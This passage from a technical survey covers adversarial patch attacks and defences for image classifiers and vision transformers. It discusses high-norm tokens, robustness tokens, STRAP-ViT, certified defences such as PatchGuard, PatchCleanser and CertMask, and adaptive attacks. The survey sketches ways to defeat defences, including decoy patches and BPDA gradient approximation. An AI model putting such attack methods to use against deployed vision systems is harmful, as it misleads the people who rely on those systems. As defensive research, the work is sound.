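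The effect would be large with the settings that Yu and colleagues recommend. If 192 of 196 image tokens have length 20 and the other four have length 100, the mean is 21.6 and a limit of 1.1 times the mean is 23.8. Clipping would remove about three quarters of the length of the four long tokens, so later blocks would change their direction about four times as fast. The loss of accuracy is hard to predict from Jiang and colleagues' experiment, because setting the register neurons to zero is harsher than clipping. But clipping would weaken a mechanism that OpenCLIP uses on clean images, and it would weaken a patch only gradually.

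### Making tokens longer to hide misleading text

Jiang and colleagues also found a case in which increasing the norms of some tokens protects the model from a typographic attack, which is a misleading word written in the picture, such as the name of another object. They used a text-recognition program to find the largest area of text in each picture, then moved the high norms onto the tokens there. They tested this on about 1,000 photographs with such text, asking OpenAI's CLIP model to choose between the object's true name and the written word.

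Changing about 0.02% of the neurons cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. The rate fell to 7.6% when the text area, about 10% of the input, was painted in its average colour. Both methods evidently removed the word, which fits the earlier finding that high-norm tokens lose the content of their own square of the image.

None of these images contained an optimised patch. A text-recognition program would not find an abstract adversarial pattern, so the method would need another way to locate it, and Jiang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. The experiment still shows that a large norm does not always mean a large harmful influence. A feature vector with a large norm outweighs its neighbours when a ResNet averages them, but increasing a token's norm in CLIP can erase the content that caused the error.

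### Differences between architectures

High-norm tokens behave differently in different models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated Darcet and colleagues' tests and extended them to more networks. It confirmed the main findings for the giant version of DINOv2, where high-norm tokens were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in areas with little information.

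Model size alone does not predict whether a transformer will have high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues had linked them to models with more than 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in much smaller ones. OpenCLIP's Base model had at least as many as its Huge model, and the small version of DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labelled images, had them too. The small and base versions of DINOv2 did not.

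Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the 2% with the largest norms in each model. To compare the information in different tokens, they trained one linear classifier to predict the object's class from a single token and another to predict the token's original position. The table gives the accuracy of both in per cent.

| Model | Object, normal token | Object, high-norm token | Position, normal token | Position, high-norm token |
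|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2 | 69.5 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| DeiT-III, medium | 69.2 | 79.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6 | 57.0 | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Swin, small | 74.1 | 76.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 100.0 |

Every model has a top 2% of tokens by norm, even if none of them stands out, so the small DINOv2 model is a useful control. Its top 2% and its other tokens were almost equally good for identifying the object, whereas high-norm tokens in the first three models were better than the others by 10 to 18 points. Only the giant DINOv2 model showed a clear loss of position information, but in a separate test, high-norm tokens from each of the first three models were worse at reconstructing the pixels of their own square.

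The last two rows show hierarchical transformers, which combine tokens into coarser grids in deeper layers. In PVT-b2, high-norm tokens were perfect predictors of their own position but worse predictors of the object's class than normal tokens. A possible reason is that they occur in only a few fixed places. A defence that treats high-norm tokens as stores of global information would be wrong for this network.

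Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish high norm from high attention, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as the same thing. In the large DINOv2 model, they found tokens that received high attention from the class token without having an unusual norm. This is consistent with how attention is computed, since the direction of a key can matter as much as its length. Searching for high-norm tokens would miss these tokens, which a search for high attention would find in clean images.

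### Massive activations under attack

A single channel can account for most of a token's norm. For example, if 767 of a token's values are about 1 and the remaining one is 100, its norm is about 104. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that setting these values to zero made models perform worse, so an attacker might do damage by suppressing them.

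Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, examined this possibility while developing a defence. They add ten learned tokens $r$ to the input of an already trained transformer $f$ and leave its weights unchanged. They train the new tokens to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(f([r,x]),f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x^{\text{adv}}]),f(x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is a clean image and $x^{\text{adv}}$ an attacked version of it. The first term keeps the features of clean images close to the original ones. The second pulls the features of attacked images back towards those of the clean image. Training took about 200 steps on 1,600 images.

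All the attacks made faint changes to the whole image rather than adding a patch. In the main tests, Pulfer and colleagues ran PGD for 30 steps, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The table gives DINOv2's percentage accuracy on ImageNet.

| DINOv2 model | Clean, original | Clean, with added tokens | Attacked, original | Attacked, with added tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 80.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
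| Base | 83.4 | 83.1 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Large | 85.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 | 62.9 |
| Giant | 85.2 | 85.6 | 0.3 | 63.1 |

The tokens also helped against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, although they were trained only on PGD. The large model's accuracy rose from 1.8% to 60.1%.

Pulfer and colleagues optimised every attack on the original model, assuming that the added tokens were secret. They call the attacks white-box because the attacker knew the model's weights, but the attacks were not adaptive. An attacker who had the tokens could compute gradients through them, and Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that one without them could quickly train a similar set. The figures therefore show only that the tokens disrupt attacks made for the unprotected model, which is a much weaker result than FNC's against patches optimised through its clipping layers.

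Pulfer and colleagues plotted the largest absolute activation in each layer of three large models for a single image and its attacked version.

| Model | Effect of the attack on the largest activations | Effect of the added tokens on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Much lower | Back to about the clean level |
| OpenCLIP | Much lower | Raised again, apparently above the clean level |
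| DeiT-III | Somewhat higher, mainly in the last few layers | Closer to the clean level |

In two of the three models, the attack reduced the extreme values. Clipping only lowers values, so it could not restore them. If patches have a similar effect on some transformers, a defence that looks only for unusually large activations could miss the reduction.

One image per model is too little to establish the pattern. Restoring massive activations also cannot fully explain why the added tokens work, because the tokens helped the small DINOv2 model too, and massive activations occur mainly in larger models. The tokens were trained to restore the final features, and this may have restored the intermediate activations as a side effect.

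Ordinary registers gave no comparable protection. The DINOv2 models with registers but no robustness tokens kept at most 0.9% accuracy under the PGD attack. Registers can still help with natural variation. In *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, which did not test attacks, Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the class token together with the average of the registers, instead of the average of the image tokens. With the giant DINOv2 model, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are difficult to classify, from 75.4% to 78.1%.

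### The norm of a patch's token

*Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial patches usually produce large norms in the corresponding tokens of the early layers, and that these tokens attract an abnormal amount of attention. This is the closest counterpart to the long feature vectors in ResNet-50. The team overlaps with the one behind FNC.

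Layer normalisation rescales tokens, so a large norm cannot by itself increase the attention a token receives. A patch probably increases its token's norm by driving some channels to extreme values, which also changes the token's direction. The new direction remains after normalisation and can produce a key that matches many queries. The extreme channel values would then cause both the large norm and the abnormal attention.

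The depth at which norms become large matters for a defence. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the natural high-norm tokens appear only from layer 6 of 12. If a patch's tokens develop high norms before layer 6, limiting norms in the first five layers could affect the patch without altering the natural high-norm tokens. Testing this would require the norms of patched and clean tokens in every layer, but no layer-by-layer record comparable with the one for ResNet-50 has been found for a vision transformer. The measurements would also have to cover several architectures, since the natural tokens differ so much between them.

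### Limiting how much one token can contribute

A defence can also change how attention combines tokens instead of shortening them. Standard attention returns a weighted mean, and one extreme value can shift a mean by any amount. If nine tokens have the value 1 and a tenth has the value 100, their mean is 10.9 but their median is 1. Mu and Wagner (2021), in *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention*, placed their defence inside the attention operation. In general, a robust average limits the effect of both extreme value vectors and large attention weights.

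Hongwei Yu and colleagues (2023) restrict the attention matrix so that the patched region has less influence on the other tokens. They tested the method on ImageNet with universal patches and report better robustness with satisfactory clean accuracy. They describe the attacks as white-box, which should mean that the attacker also had access to the restriction, but researchers do not always use the term that way, as the tests of robustness tokens show.

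*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) defends networks that label every pixel by capping individual attention weights and dropping some of them at random. Both steps keep the output from depending too heavily on one token. Gu and colleagues' temperature has a similar purpose, but it flattens all the weights instead of only the largest.

A cap on the attention each token can receive is most effective against a patch that fills exactly one token's square, the case in which Lovisotto and colleagues' Attention-Fool attack was so strong. Suppose that such a patch's token receives 87% of a query's attention and the other 196 tokens share 13%. A 5% cap, with the excess divided among the other tokens, cuts the patch's share to 5% and raises theirs to 95%. But the cap applies to each token separately, and a patch of 40 by 40 pixels touches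 at least nine squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so its tokens could still receive 45% in total.

A cap would also affect clean images. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of tokens that receive disproportionate attention while carrying little useful information. In vision transformers, these "attention sinks" are typically background squares. One common explanation is that a query's attention weights must add up to one even when it matches nothing in the image, and placing that weight on a sink lets the attention head contribute almost nothing.

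One way to identify a sink is to add up the attention each token receives and flag any total far above the average. In a network with 197 tokens, the average total is 1 and the highest possible total is 197. A patch that draws nearly all of a head's attention comes close to this maximum, but a strong natural sink could too, so attention alone is not enough to distinguish them. A harmful patch also needs to change the other tokens, whereas a natural sink's value vector may be close to zero and so contribute little to them.

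Some defences first locate the patch's tokens. In *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied attention-based patches that cover 1% to 3% of the image and reduce accuracy to 0%. They observed that these patches are active in only a few layers and have little effect on how attention develops in the others. Their defence detected more than 95% of the patches.

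A detection rate does not measure robust accuracy. The defence's overall performance also depends on how often the detector flags clean images, a particular risk in models with natural sinks, and on how well the classifier works after the defence removes the suspicious tokens. The observation about layers is still useful, because an average over the whole network could hide the effect of a patch that acts in only a few layers.

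### How STRAP-ViT finds suspicious tokens

*STRAP-ViT* examines each token after position embeddings are added but before the first transformer block, so it acts before the natural high-norm tokens form. At that point, attention has not yet mixed information between tokens, so only tokens that overlap the patch can differ from those of the clean image.

The method first converts the channels of a token $z$ into a probability distribution, $p=\text{softmax}(z/T)$, where $T$ is a temperature. It compares this with $q$, the average distribution at the same position over a set of clean images. The score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

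$$s=\sqrt{H\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(q)}$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and at most about 0.83.

The score depends on both a token's direction and its length. For example, with two channels, a reference that gives each a probability of 0.5, and $T=1$, a token with the values 1 and 0 has a score of 0.17. A token with the values 5 and 0 points in the same direction but has a score of 0.45. A high score could therefore come from a long token, an unusual pattern across channels, or both.

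*STRAP-ViT* reports that tokens under a patch have higher entropy than other tokens. This does not fit easily with the large early norms that Hongwei Yu and colleagues describe, because increasing a token's norm without changing its direction makes its softmax distribution more uneven and lowers its entropy. The two findings may concern different layers or different patches. *STRAP-ViT* gives no token norms, and its success in finding patches is not evidence that the tokens under them have large norms.

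### What STRAP-ViT does to the tokens

After selecting the suspicious tokens, the defence randomly chooses one, two or all three of the following operations for each token and applies them in random order:

- a projection that brings the token's norm down to a fixed limit $r$
- a linear contraction and shift
- a softmax, which turns the token's values into positive numbers that add up to one

The projection can use different norms. With the Euclidean norm, it shortens the token and keeps its direction, as FNC does. With the maximum norm, it limits each channel's magnitude separately. With the sum of absolute values, it reduces all channel magnitudes by the same amount, setting the smallest to zero. The last two can change the token's direction, and therefore the input to the first attention layer. A Euclidean projection would leave that input almost unchanged because of layer normalisation.

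*STRAP-ViT* chooses with equal probability among seven combinations of operations, four of which include the norm projection. The other operations also change the tokens drastically, and the paper says that the transformations remove information. The results are therefore more like those of masking a patch than those of testing token length. Isolating the effect of length would require a version that used only the Euclidean projection.

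### Accuracy on ViT-B/16 and DINOv2

The main trials used three types of patch. The first follows Brown and colleagues, the second follows LaVAN by Karmon and colleagues, and the third is GDPA, in which a separate network generates the patch. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet for the smallest and largest patches. The DINOv2 model had a classifier trained on top.

| Image | ViT-B/16, no defence | ViT-B/16, STRAP-ViT | DINOv2, no defence | DINOv2, STRAP-ViT |
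|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 80.5 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Brown-style, 40 × 40 pixels | 3.6 | 78.8 | 7.2 | 83.9 |
| Brown-style, 50 × 50 pixels | 1.2 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 83.8 |
| LaVAN, 40 × 40 pixels | 7.4 | 79.2 | 13.0 | 83.2 |
| LaVAN, 50 × 50 pixels | 0.3 | 78.5 | 4.1 | 82.2 |
| GDPA, 40 × 40 pixels | 31.9 | 77.2 | 37.6 | 81.0 |
| GDPA, 50 × 50 pixels | 12.9 | 76.1 | 18.7 | 80.6 |

In every row, the defended model's accuracy under attack was within about five points of the undefended model's accuracy on clean images. If these figures are right, the patch's tokens are easy to recognise at the start of the network, and both models can classify most images without them.

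Some of the published numbers are doubtful. In another test, with several patches per image, the results for two, three and four patches are identical to those for the three sizes of GDPA patch. One top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the five most likely, is 100.3%, which is impossible. The 2.2-point rise in DINOv2's clean accuracy is also surprising, because the tokens were altered without any retraining. An independent replication would be more informative here than a small difference between two rows.

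*STRAP-ViT* sets the minimum number of altered tokens to two, four or eight and states that the defence has to cover at least half of the patch. A 40 by 40 patch has 1,600 pixels and a token in ViT-B/16 covers 256, so covering half of the patch takes at least four tokens. Covering half of two such patches takes at least seven, but the reported minimum was four. The defence must have either altered more tokens than the minimum or worked with less than half of the patches covered.

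The patches in these trials were made without regard to the defence, so the results are weak evidence of security. In the paper's comparison of defences, Local Gradient Smoothing kept 70.6% accuracy against Brown-style patches, but it gave almost no protection on ResNet-50 when Yu and colleagues optimised patches through it.

*STRAP-ViT* describes an adaptive attack in which the attacker kept the patch's divergence below the highest value found in the clean image and trained the patch to survive all three transformations. Accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. The paper does not give the patch size, the number of optimisation steps or separate results for each model, so the attack's strength is hard to judge.

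If the defence alters only the highest-scoring tokens, an attacker could make part of the patch extremely unusual as a decoy, instead of keeping the whole patch inconspicuous, and use the rest to cause the error. A 50 by 50 patch touches at least 16 squares, so even if all eight tokens the defence alters were in the decoy, at least eight others from the patch would reach the first attention layer unchanged.

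## Proofs that limit what a patch can change

Attacking a defence can't prove that it is secure, because nobody can try every patch and a better attack may always exist. The decoy patch that might get past *STRAP-ViT* is one example. A proof can cover every patch of a given size. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the defender can prove that no such patch, whatever its content or position, would change the answer. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy.

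The simplest proof assumes that a patch can affect only some locations and that each location's contribution has a fixed range. Suppose a network gives each of 100 locations a score between 0 and 1 for every class, then averages the scores. A patch that affects nine locations can change each class average by at most 9/100, or 0.09. The attacker can lower the correct class by 0.09 and raise a rival by 0.09, which shrinks the gap between them by at most 0.18. If the correct class leads every rival by more than 0.18, no such patch can change the prediction.

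In general, if $k$ of $n$ locations are within reach and scores range from $a$ to $b$, an image is safe when the lead exceeds

$$\frac{2k(b-a)}{n}$$

A more precise check leaves out the nine locations a patch could reach from one position and computes the lead from the other 91. Suppose the total lead is 0.15, and the nine locations contributed 0.02 of it, leaving 0.13. The attacker can reduce this by at most 0.09, by giving the rival a score of 1 and the correct class a score of 0 at all nine locations, so the image is safe from a patch at that position. The defender repeats the check for every other position.

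An ordinary ResNet-50 meets neither condition. Its activations have no upper limit, and its theoretical receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. The effective field is much smaller, but a proof cannot rely on it because an optimised patch might act through even weak connections. Feature norm clipping does not fix this, because larger patch features raise the clipping limit and the patch can still affect every location.

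### Small receptive fields and clipped scores

BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace many of the 3 by 3 filters. Its variants have receptive fields of 9, 17 or 33 pixels. BagNet-17 has 26 by 26 locations on a 224-pixel image, with centres 8 pixels apart. For a patch $p$ pixels wide, a receptive field of $r$ pixels and a step of $s$ pixels, *PatchGuard* gives the width of the affected area, in locations, as

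$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

A patch covering 2% of the image is about 32 pixels wide, so it can affect at most 36 of the 676 locations (6 by 6). Each location adds its own share to the pooled class score, so the defender can use a separate class score, or logit, for each location.

*Clipped BagNet* (Zhanyuan Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) limits each of these local logits $u$ with the function $\tanh(0.05u-1)$, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A logit of 60 becomes 0.96 and one of 6,000 becomes 1.00, so extreme values give the attacker almost no extra influence. If a patch reaches $k$ locations, it cannot change the prediction when the correct class leads every other class by more than $2k$ in the sum over the remaining locations. For a patch that reaches 36 locations, the lead summed over the other 640 must be more than 72.

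A low cap on logits also removes useful evidence. With a small receptive field, few locations show enough of the object to identify it, and those few need large logits to decide the result. When *PatchGuard* capped positive logits at 5 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, BagNet-17's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 87.9%. The same cap lowered ResNet-50's accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.0%.

### PatchGuard's dilemma for the attacker

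*PatchGuard* avoids this loss by leaving large logits uncapped and removing the region where they are concentrated. It is based on a test of ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet images and a patch covering 3% of each image. The patch raised the share of locations with a wrong local prediction from 59.9% to 84.4%, or by about 12 of 49 locations, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images. The patch also produced extremely large logits for the wrong class. In a network with small receptive fields, these logits can appear only within a small window.

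For each class, the defence sets negative logits to zero, removes the window of $w$ by $w$ locations with the largest sum, and adds up the rest of the map. It then predicts the class with the highest remaining total. If negative logits were kept, an attacker could use a very negative one to cancel all the evidence for the correct class.

As a result, the defence removes strong corrupted features, and any it leaves are too weak to matter. Suppose a wrong class has logits totalling 10 outside the window that the patch controls, including 4 in its strongest clean window. If the attacker creates logits totalling 1,000, the defence removes them and leaves 10. If the attacker creates only 3, the defence removes the strongest clean window instead and leaves 9.

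To prove this in general, let $t$ be the total for the wrong class outside the patch's window, $e$ the total inside it and $e'$ the total in the window that the defence removes. Because the defence always removes the largest window, $e'\geq e$, and the remaining total is

$$t+e-e'\leq t$$

This also holds if the removed window only partly overlaps the patch's. The attacker can at most reduce the correct class's logits in the patch's window to zero, after which the defence removes the strongest remaining window. If the correct class started with 40 and lost 6 to the patch and 5 to the defence, it would still have 29, above the wrong class's maximum of 10. An image is certified if the correct class scores higher than every other class for every position of the patch.

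The defence removes a window from clean images too, but this rarely changes the result. On ImageNette, removing windows of 8 by 8 locations lowered BagNet-17's average accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.7%. Removing a window only when it holds more than a set share of a class's evidence greatly reduces certified accuracy. If the threshold is 60%, an attacker who stays just below it can leave a wrong class with up to 2.5 times $t$. Against 2% patches on ImageNette, this threshold raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 95.5% but cut certified accuracy from 86.7% to 38.7%.

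### Results on ImageNet and the cost in accuracy

*PatchGuard* also applied its method to De-randomized Smoothing, a 2020 defence by Levine and Feizi that classifies narrow strips of the image separately and takes a majority vote. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for a square patch anywhere in the image. Clean accuracy is for the settings used against 1% patches.

| Defence | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
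|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| De-randomized Smoothing | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| PatchGuard with strips | 44.1 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 55.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |

Removing the suspicious window explains only part of PatchGuard's advantage over Clipped BagNet, because PatchGuard's networks were also trained in a way that directly improves the provable bound. The comparison with De-randomized Smoothing, which uses strips, has fewer confounding differences. De-randomized Smoothing counts how many votes a patch could change but ignores their positions. PatchGuard also uses the fact that these votes must be adjacent, which adds one to two points.

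Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from BagNet-17's small receptive field. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly and BagNet-17 56.5%, and adding PatchGuard lowers accuracy by another 1.4 points. On ImageNette, where a small detail is often enough to distinguish the ten classes, BagNet-17 is less than four points behind ResNet-50.

A larger receptive field improves clean accuracy, but it lets the patch affect more feature locations. On ImageNette, BagNet-33 had 96.3% clean accuracy and 86.0% certified accuracy against 2% patches, while BagNet-17 had 95.0% and 86.7%. BagNet-9, which has the smallest receptive field of the three, was worse on both measures, at 91.8% and 82.8%, so shrinking the field too far loses more evidence than it protects.

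### How ScaleCert narrows the search

In *ScaleCert*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) keep the ordinary receptive field of ResNet-50 but limit what passes through the first layers. They sum the activations across channels at each position of an early layer, keep the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest sums, and set the rest to zero. They call the remaining positions superficial important neurons and retrain the network to use only these.

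The idea came from comparing 10,000 ImageNet images with and without a patch optimised for the class "toaster". Han and colleagues clustered the 200 positions with the strongest first-layer activations in each image. About 75% of the patched images had a single cluster, while more than 75% of the clean ones had over three. This fits the detection trials in which SpaNN found patches from the arrangement of first-layer activations.

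ScaleCert searches for a patch by tracing the surviving positions back to the pixels that influence them. It then covers only windows of the image that overlap those pixels, one at a time, and runs the network again for each. If the predictions disagree in a way that suggests a patch, it raises an alarm. An earlier defence, Minority Reports, covers every possible position, which takes 36,481 runs and about 49 seconds per image for a 2% patch. ScaleCert needs fewer than 100 windows, and Han and colleagues reduced the number to 25 and the time to 0.22 seconds by merging neighbouring windows.

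Skipping the other windows does not let additional attacks go undetected. If a patch's activations are too weak to survive, ScaleCert sets them to zero, so they cannot affect later layers. If they survive, the patch lies within the area that ScaleCert searches, and at least one window covers it completely. The network then receives the same input as it would if that window covered the clean image. If the clean image keeps its correct label under every relevant window, a patch that causes an error must also make the masked and unmasked predictions disagree.

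The proof therefore does not assume that patches activate the first layer strongly. They usually do, which helps explain why the search can be short.

ScaleCert's certified accuracy was 60.4% for patches covering 1% of the image, 55.4% for 2%, 52.8% for 3% and 42.7% for 8%. Its accuracy on clean images was 62.8% with the settings for 1% patches and 56.4% with those for 3%, while the retrained network alone reached about 75%. The gap between ScaleCert and the network alone probably comes from false alarms, which occur when covering part of a clean image changes its label.

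ScaleCert's guarantee is also weaker than PatchGuard's. It ensures only that the system gives the correct label or raises an alarm, so an attacker can still stop it from answering. This means ScaleCert's higher certified figures are not directly comparable with PatchGuard's. Baseline figures also differ. Han and colleagues list 21.9% for Clipped BagNet against 1% patches, while *PatchGuard* lists 13.4%. In a separate trial with 5% patches, covering the area ScaleCert located raised accuracy from 14.0% to 85.8%, but no proof guarantees that recovery.

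### Masking pixels without examining features

A defence can also give a guarantee without using activations. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks parts of the input image and uses only the resulting labels. Wherever a patch of the assumed size is placed, at least one mask covers it completely. The method works with any classifier, including a vision transformer.

PatchCleanser first applies each mask to the image separately. If all the predictions agree, it returns the label they share. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and combines it with every other mask. If the predictions for these pairs all match that mask's own prediction, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

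PatchCleanser certifies an image if the clean version keeps its correct label under every pair of masks. If a patch makes most single-mask predictions wrong, the mask that hides the patch still gives the correct label, and it passes the test because adding a second mask does not change that label. Any mask that gives a wrong label fails, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If most single-mask predictions are correct, the wrong ones fail for the same reason, and PatchCleanser returns the majority label.

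With PatchCleanser, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. Without a defence, its clean accuracy was 84.8%, so avoiding small receptive fields removes nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy. The remaining drawback is computing time, because the number of possible mask pairs grows with the square of the number of masks.

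*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses only one round of masking. It places the masks so that $k$ of them each completely hide any possible patch, with $k=6$ in the main trials. If the predictions disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority label if there is none. The table compares ImageNet results in per cent, with clean accuracy again for the 1% setting.

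| Defence | Network | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PatchCleanser | ResNet | 81.7 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| PatchCleanser | ViT-B/16 | 84.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| CertMask | ResNet | 81.9 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| CertMask | ViT-B/16 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 |

CertMask's figures are the highest, but they probably do not guarantee the correct label. Lyu and colleagues' four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover every position, and none of them shows that the vote returns the correct label.

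The published formula gives 1,176 masks (42 by 28) for a 2% patch, and six of them hide the patch. Suppose the patch makes the network predict "toaster" for all the other 1,170 masked images. The correct label then appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns it. But if one of those 1,170 images is still classified correctly, perhaps because only a sliver of the patch is visible, the correct label appears seven times. No label then appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the majority label, "toaster".

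If Lyu and colleagues count an image as certified when its label stays the same under each mask applied alone, their figures are valid for detection, because any successful patch would make the masked predictions disagree. PatchCleanser guarantees the correct label, but under the stricter condition that the label stays the same under every pair of masks. In that case, the two sets of figures would measure different guarantees.

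### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels. A system in use receives images without labels, and some may already contain a patch. Applying PatchCleanser's condition directly to incoming images does not solve this. If a patch has changed the predicted label of a certified image, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the prediction is not the same under every mask and the image fails the check.

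Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, address this by combining up to four masks. When some pair of masks changes the label of an incoming image, MRCert looks for one mask after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged. It returns that label, and certifies it if any three further masks also leave it unchanged. The certificate covers every image that differs from the incoming one by a single patch, including the clean original, which must therefore have the same label.

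Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a more efficient masking defence from 2024, and VOT-CrossCert, which combines predictions from partial views of the image. The table below gives the October 2026 results for a vision transformer on ImageNet, in per cent. The columns marked "patched" give the share of images for which the defence can certify both the clean image and every version with one patch.

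| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16-pixel patch | Patched, 16 pixels | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Patched, 32 pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | – | 53.4 | – |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

PatchCURE certifies more clean images than MRCert but cannot certify successfully patched ones. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images, MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the successful attacks with 16-pixel square patches (about 0.5% of the image) and 24.8% with 32-pixel square patches (about 2%).

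Such a certificate shows only that the label matches the network's prediction for the clean image, so MRCert can certify a wrong label if the network misclassifies that image. All of these newer figures for guaranteed recovery from a 2% patch are lower than PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

### Assumptions about the patch

The main results assume one square patch whose maximum size the defender knows. Overestimating the size slightly reduces the share of images that can be certified. With BagNet-17 on ImageNette, *PatchGuard* certified 89.0% of images against 1% patches when the window matched the patch, and 86.0% when the window was large enough for a 4.5% patch. Underestimating the size invalidates the guarantee, because part of the patch can then remain outside the window or mask.

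Changing a patch's shape without changing its area can also let it reach more features. In BagNet-17, a 32-by-32-pixel square reaches at most 36 locations, whereas an 8-by-128-pixel strip can reach 54 and does not fit in the same window. Two separate patches that each cover 1% of the image can reach 50. The defender can extend the proofs to such cases by checking more shapes or combinations of masks, as Xiang and colleagues do for PatchCleanser, but each extension makes the conditions harder to meet. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert could certify any image against two 48-by-48-pixel patches, which together cover about 9% of the image.

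All these proofs also assume that no pixel outside the patch changes. A printed patch can cast a shadow or reflect light onto nearby surfaces, and the guarantee covers those changes only if they fall within the assumed region.

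## Attacks built to avoid large activations

Certified defences are proven to work against every patch within their assumptions. Most defences that detect or limit large activations have no such proof, so the evidence for them comes from the attacks that researchers have tried. These defences also assume that a patch cannot succeed without large activations. Ordinary attacks cannot test this assumption because their objective does not penalise large activations. If longer feature vectors raise the probability of "toaster" from 98% to 99%, the optimiser will produce them, even though 98% was already enough to fool the model. In ResNet-50, the mean incremental feature norm ratio was 3.39 and the estimated minimum was 2.2, so some of the measured activation may have been unnecessary for the attack.

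A better test makes large activations costly to the attacker and measures how much damage the patch can still do.

### Optimising through a defence

An adaptive attack needs a gradient through both the defence and the network, and many defences contain a step that blocks it. For example, a hard threshold outputs 1 if a value exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Raising the value from 0.40 to 0.41 does not change the output, so the derivative is zero and gives the optimiser no direction for improving the patch. The defence can then look robust even though an effective patch exists.

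In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around such steps. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the blocking step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For example, replacing the threshold above with a sigmoid of steepness 10 gives a slope of about 2 at 0.40, which the optimiser can follow. A simpler substitute, the straight-through estimator, treats the step as if it left its input unchanged, so the slope is 1. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation.

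*RADAP* (2023), which proposes a defence for face recognition, compared several defences under BPDA attacks. JPEG compression and Local Gradient Smoothing gave weak protection. Defense against Occlusion Attacks, which relies on adversarial training and has no blocking step, performed about as well against adaptive attacks as against ordinary ones.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, but that those with complex or random components held up relatively well. This is partly because randomness makes the attack harder to train. Such protection is weaker than if no effective patch existed, because an attacker with more computing time can average over more runs.

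Feature norm clipping (FNC) shrinks gradients at the patch but does not block them. Optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps, so they can still make progress when the gradient is small everywhere.

### Z-Mask's activation-aware patches

Rossolini and colleagues tested the link between activation and damage by putting both into the attacker's objective:

$$\hat{\delta}_\beta=\arg\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\gamma}\big[(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{OZ}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{Adv}\big]$$

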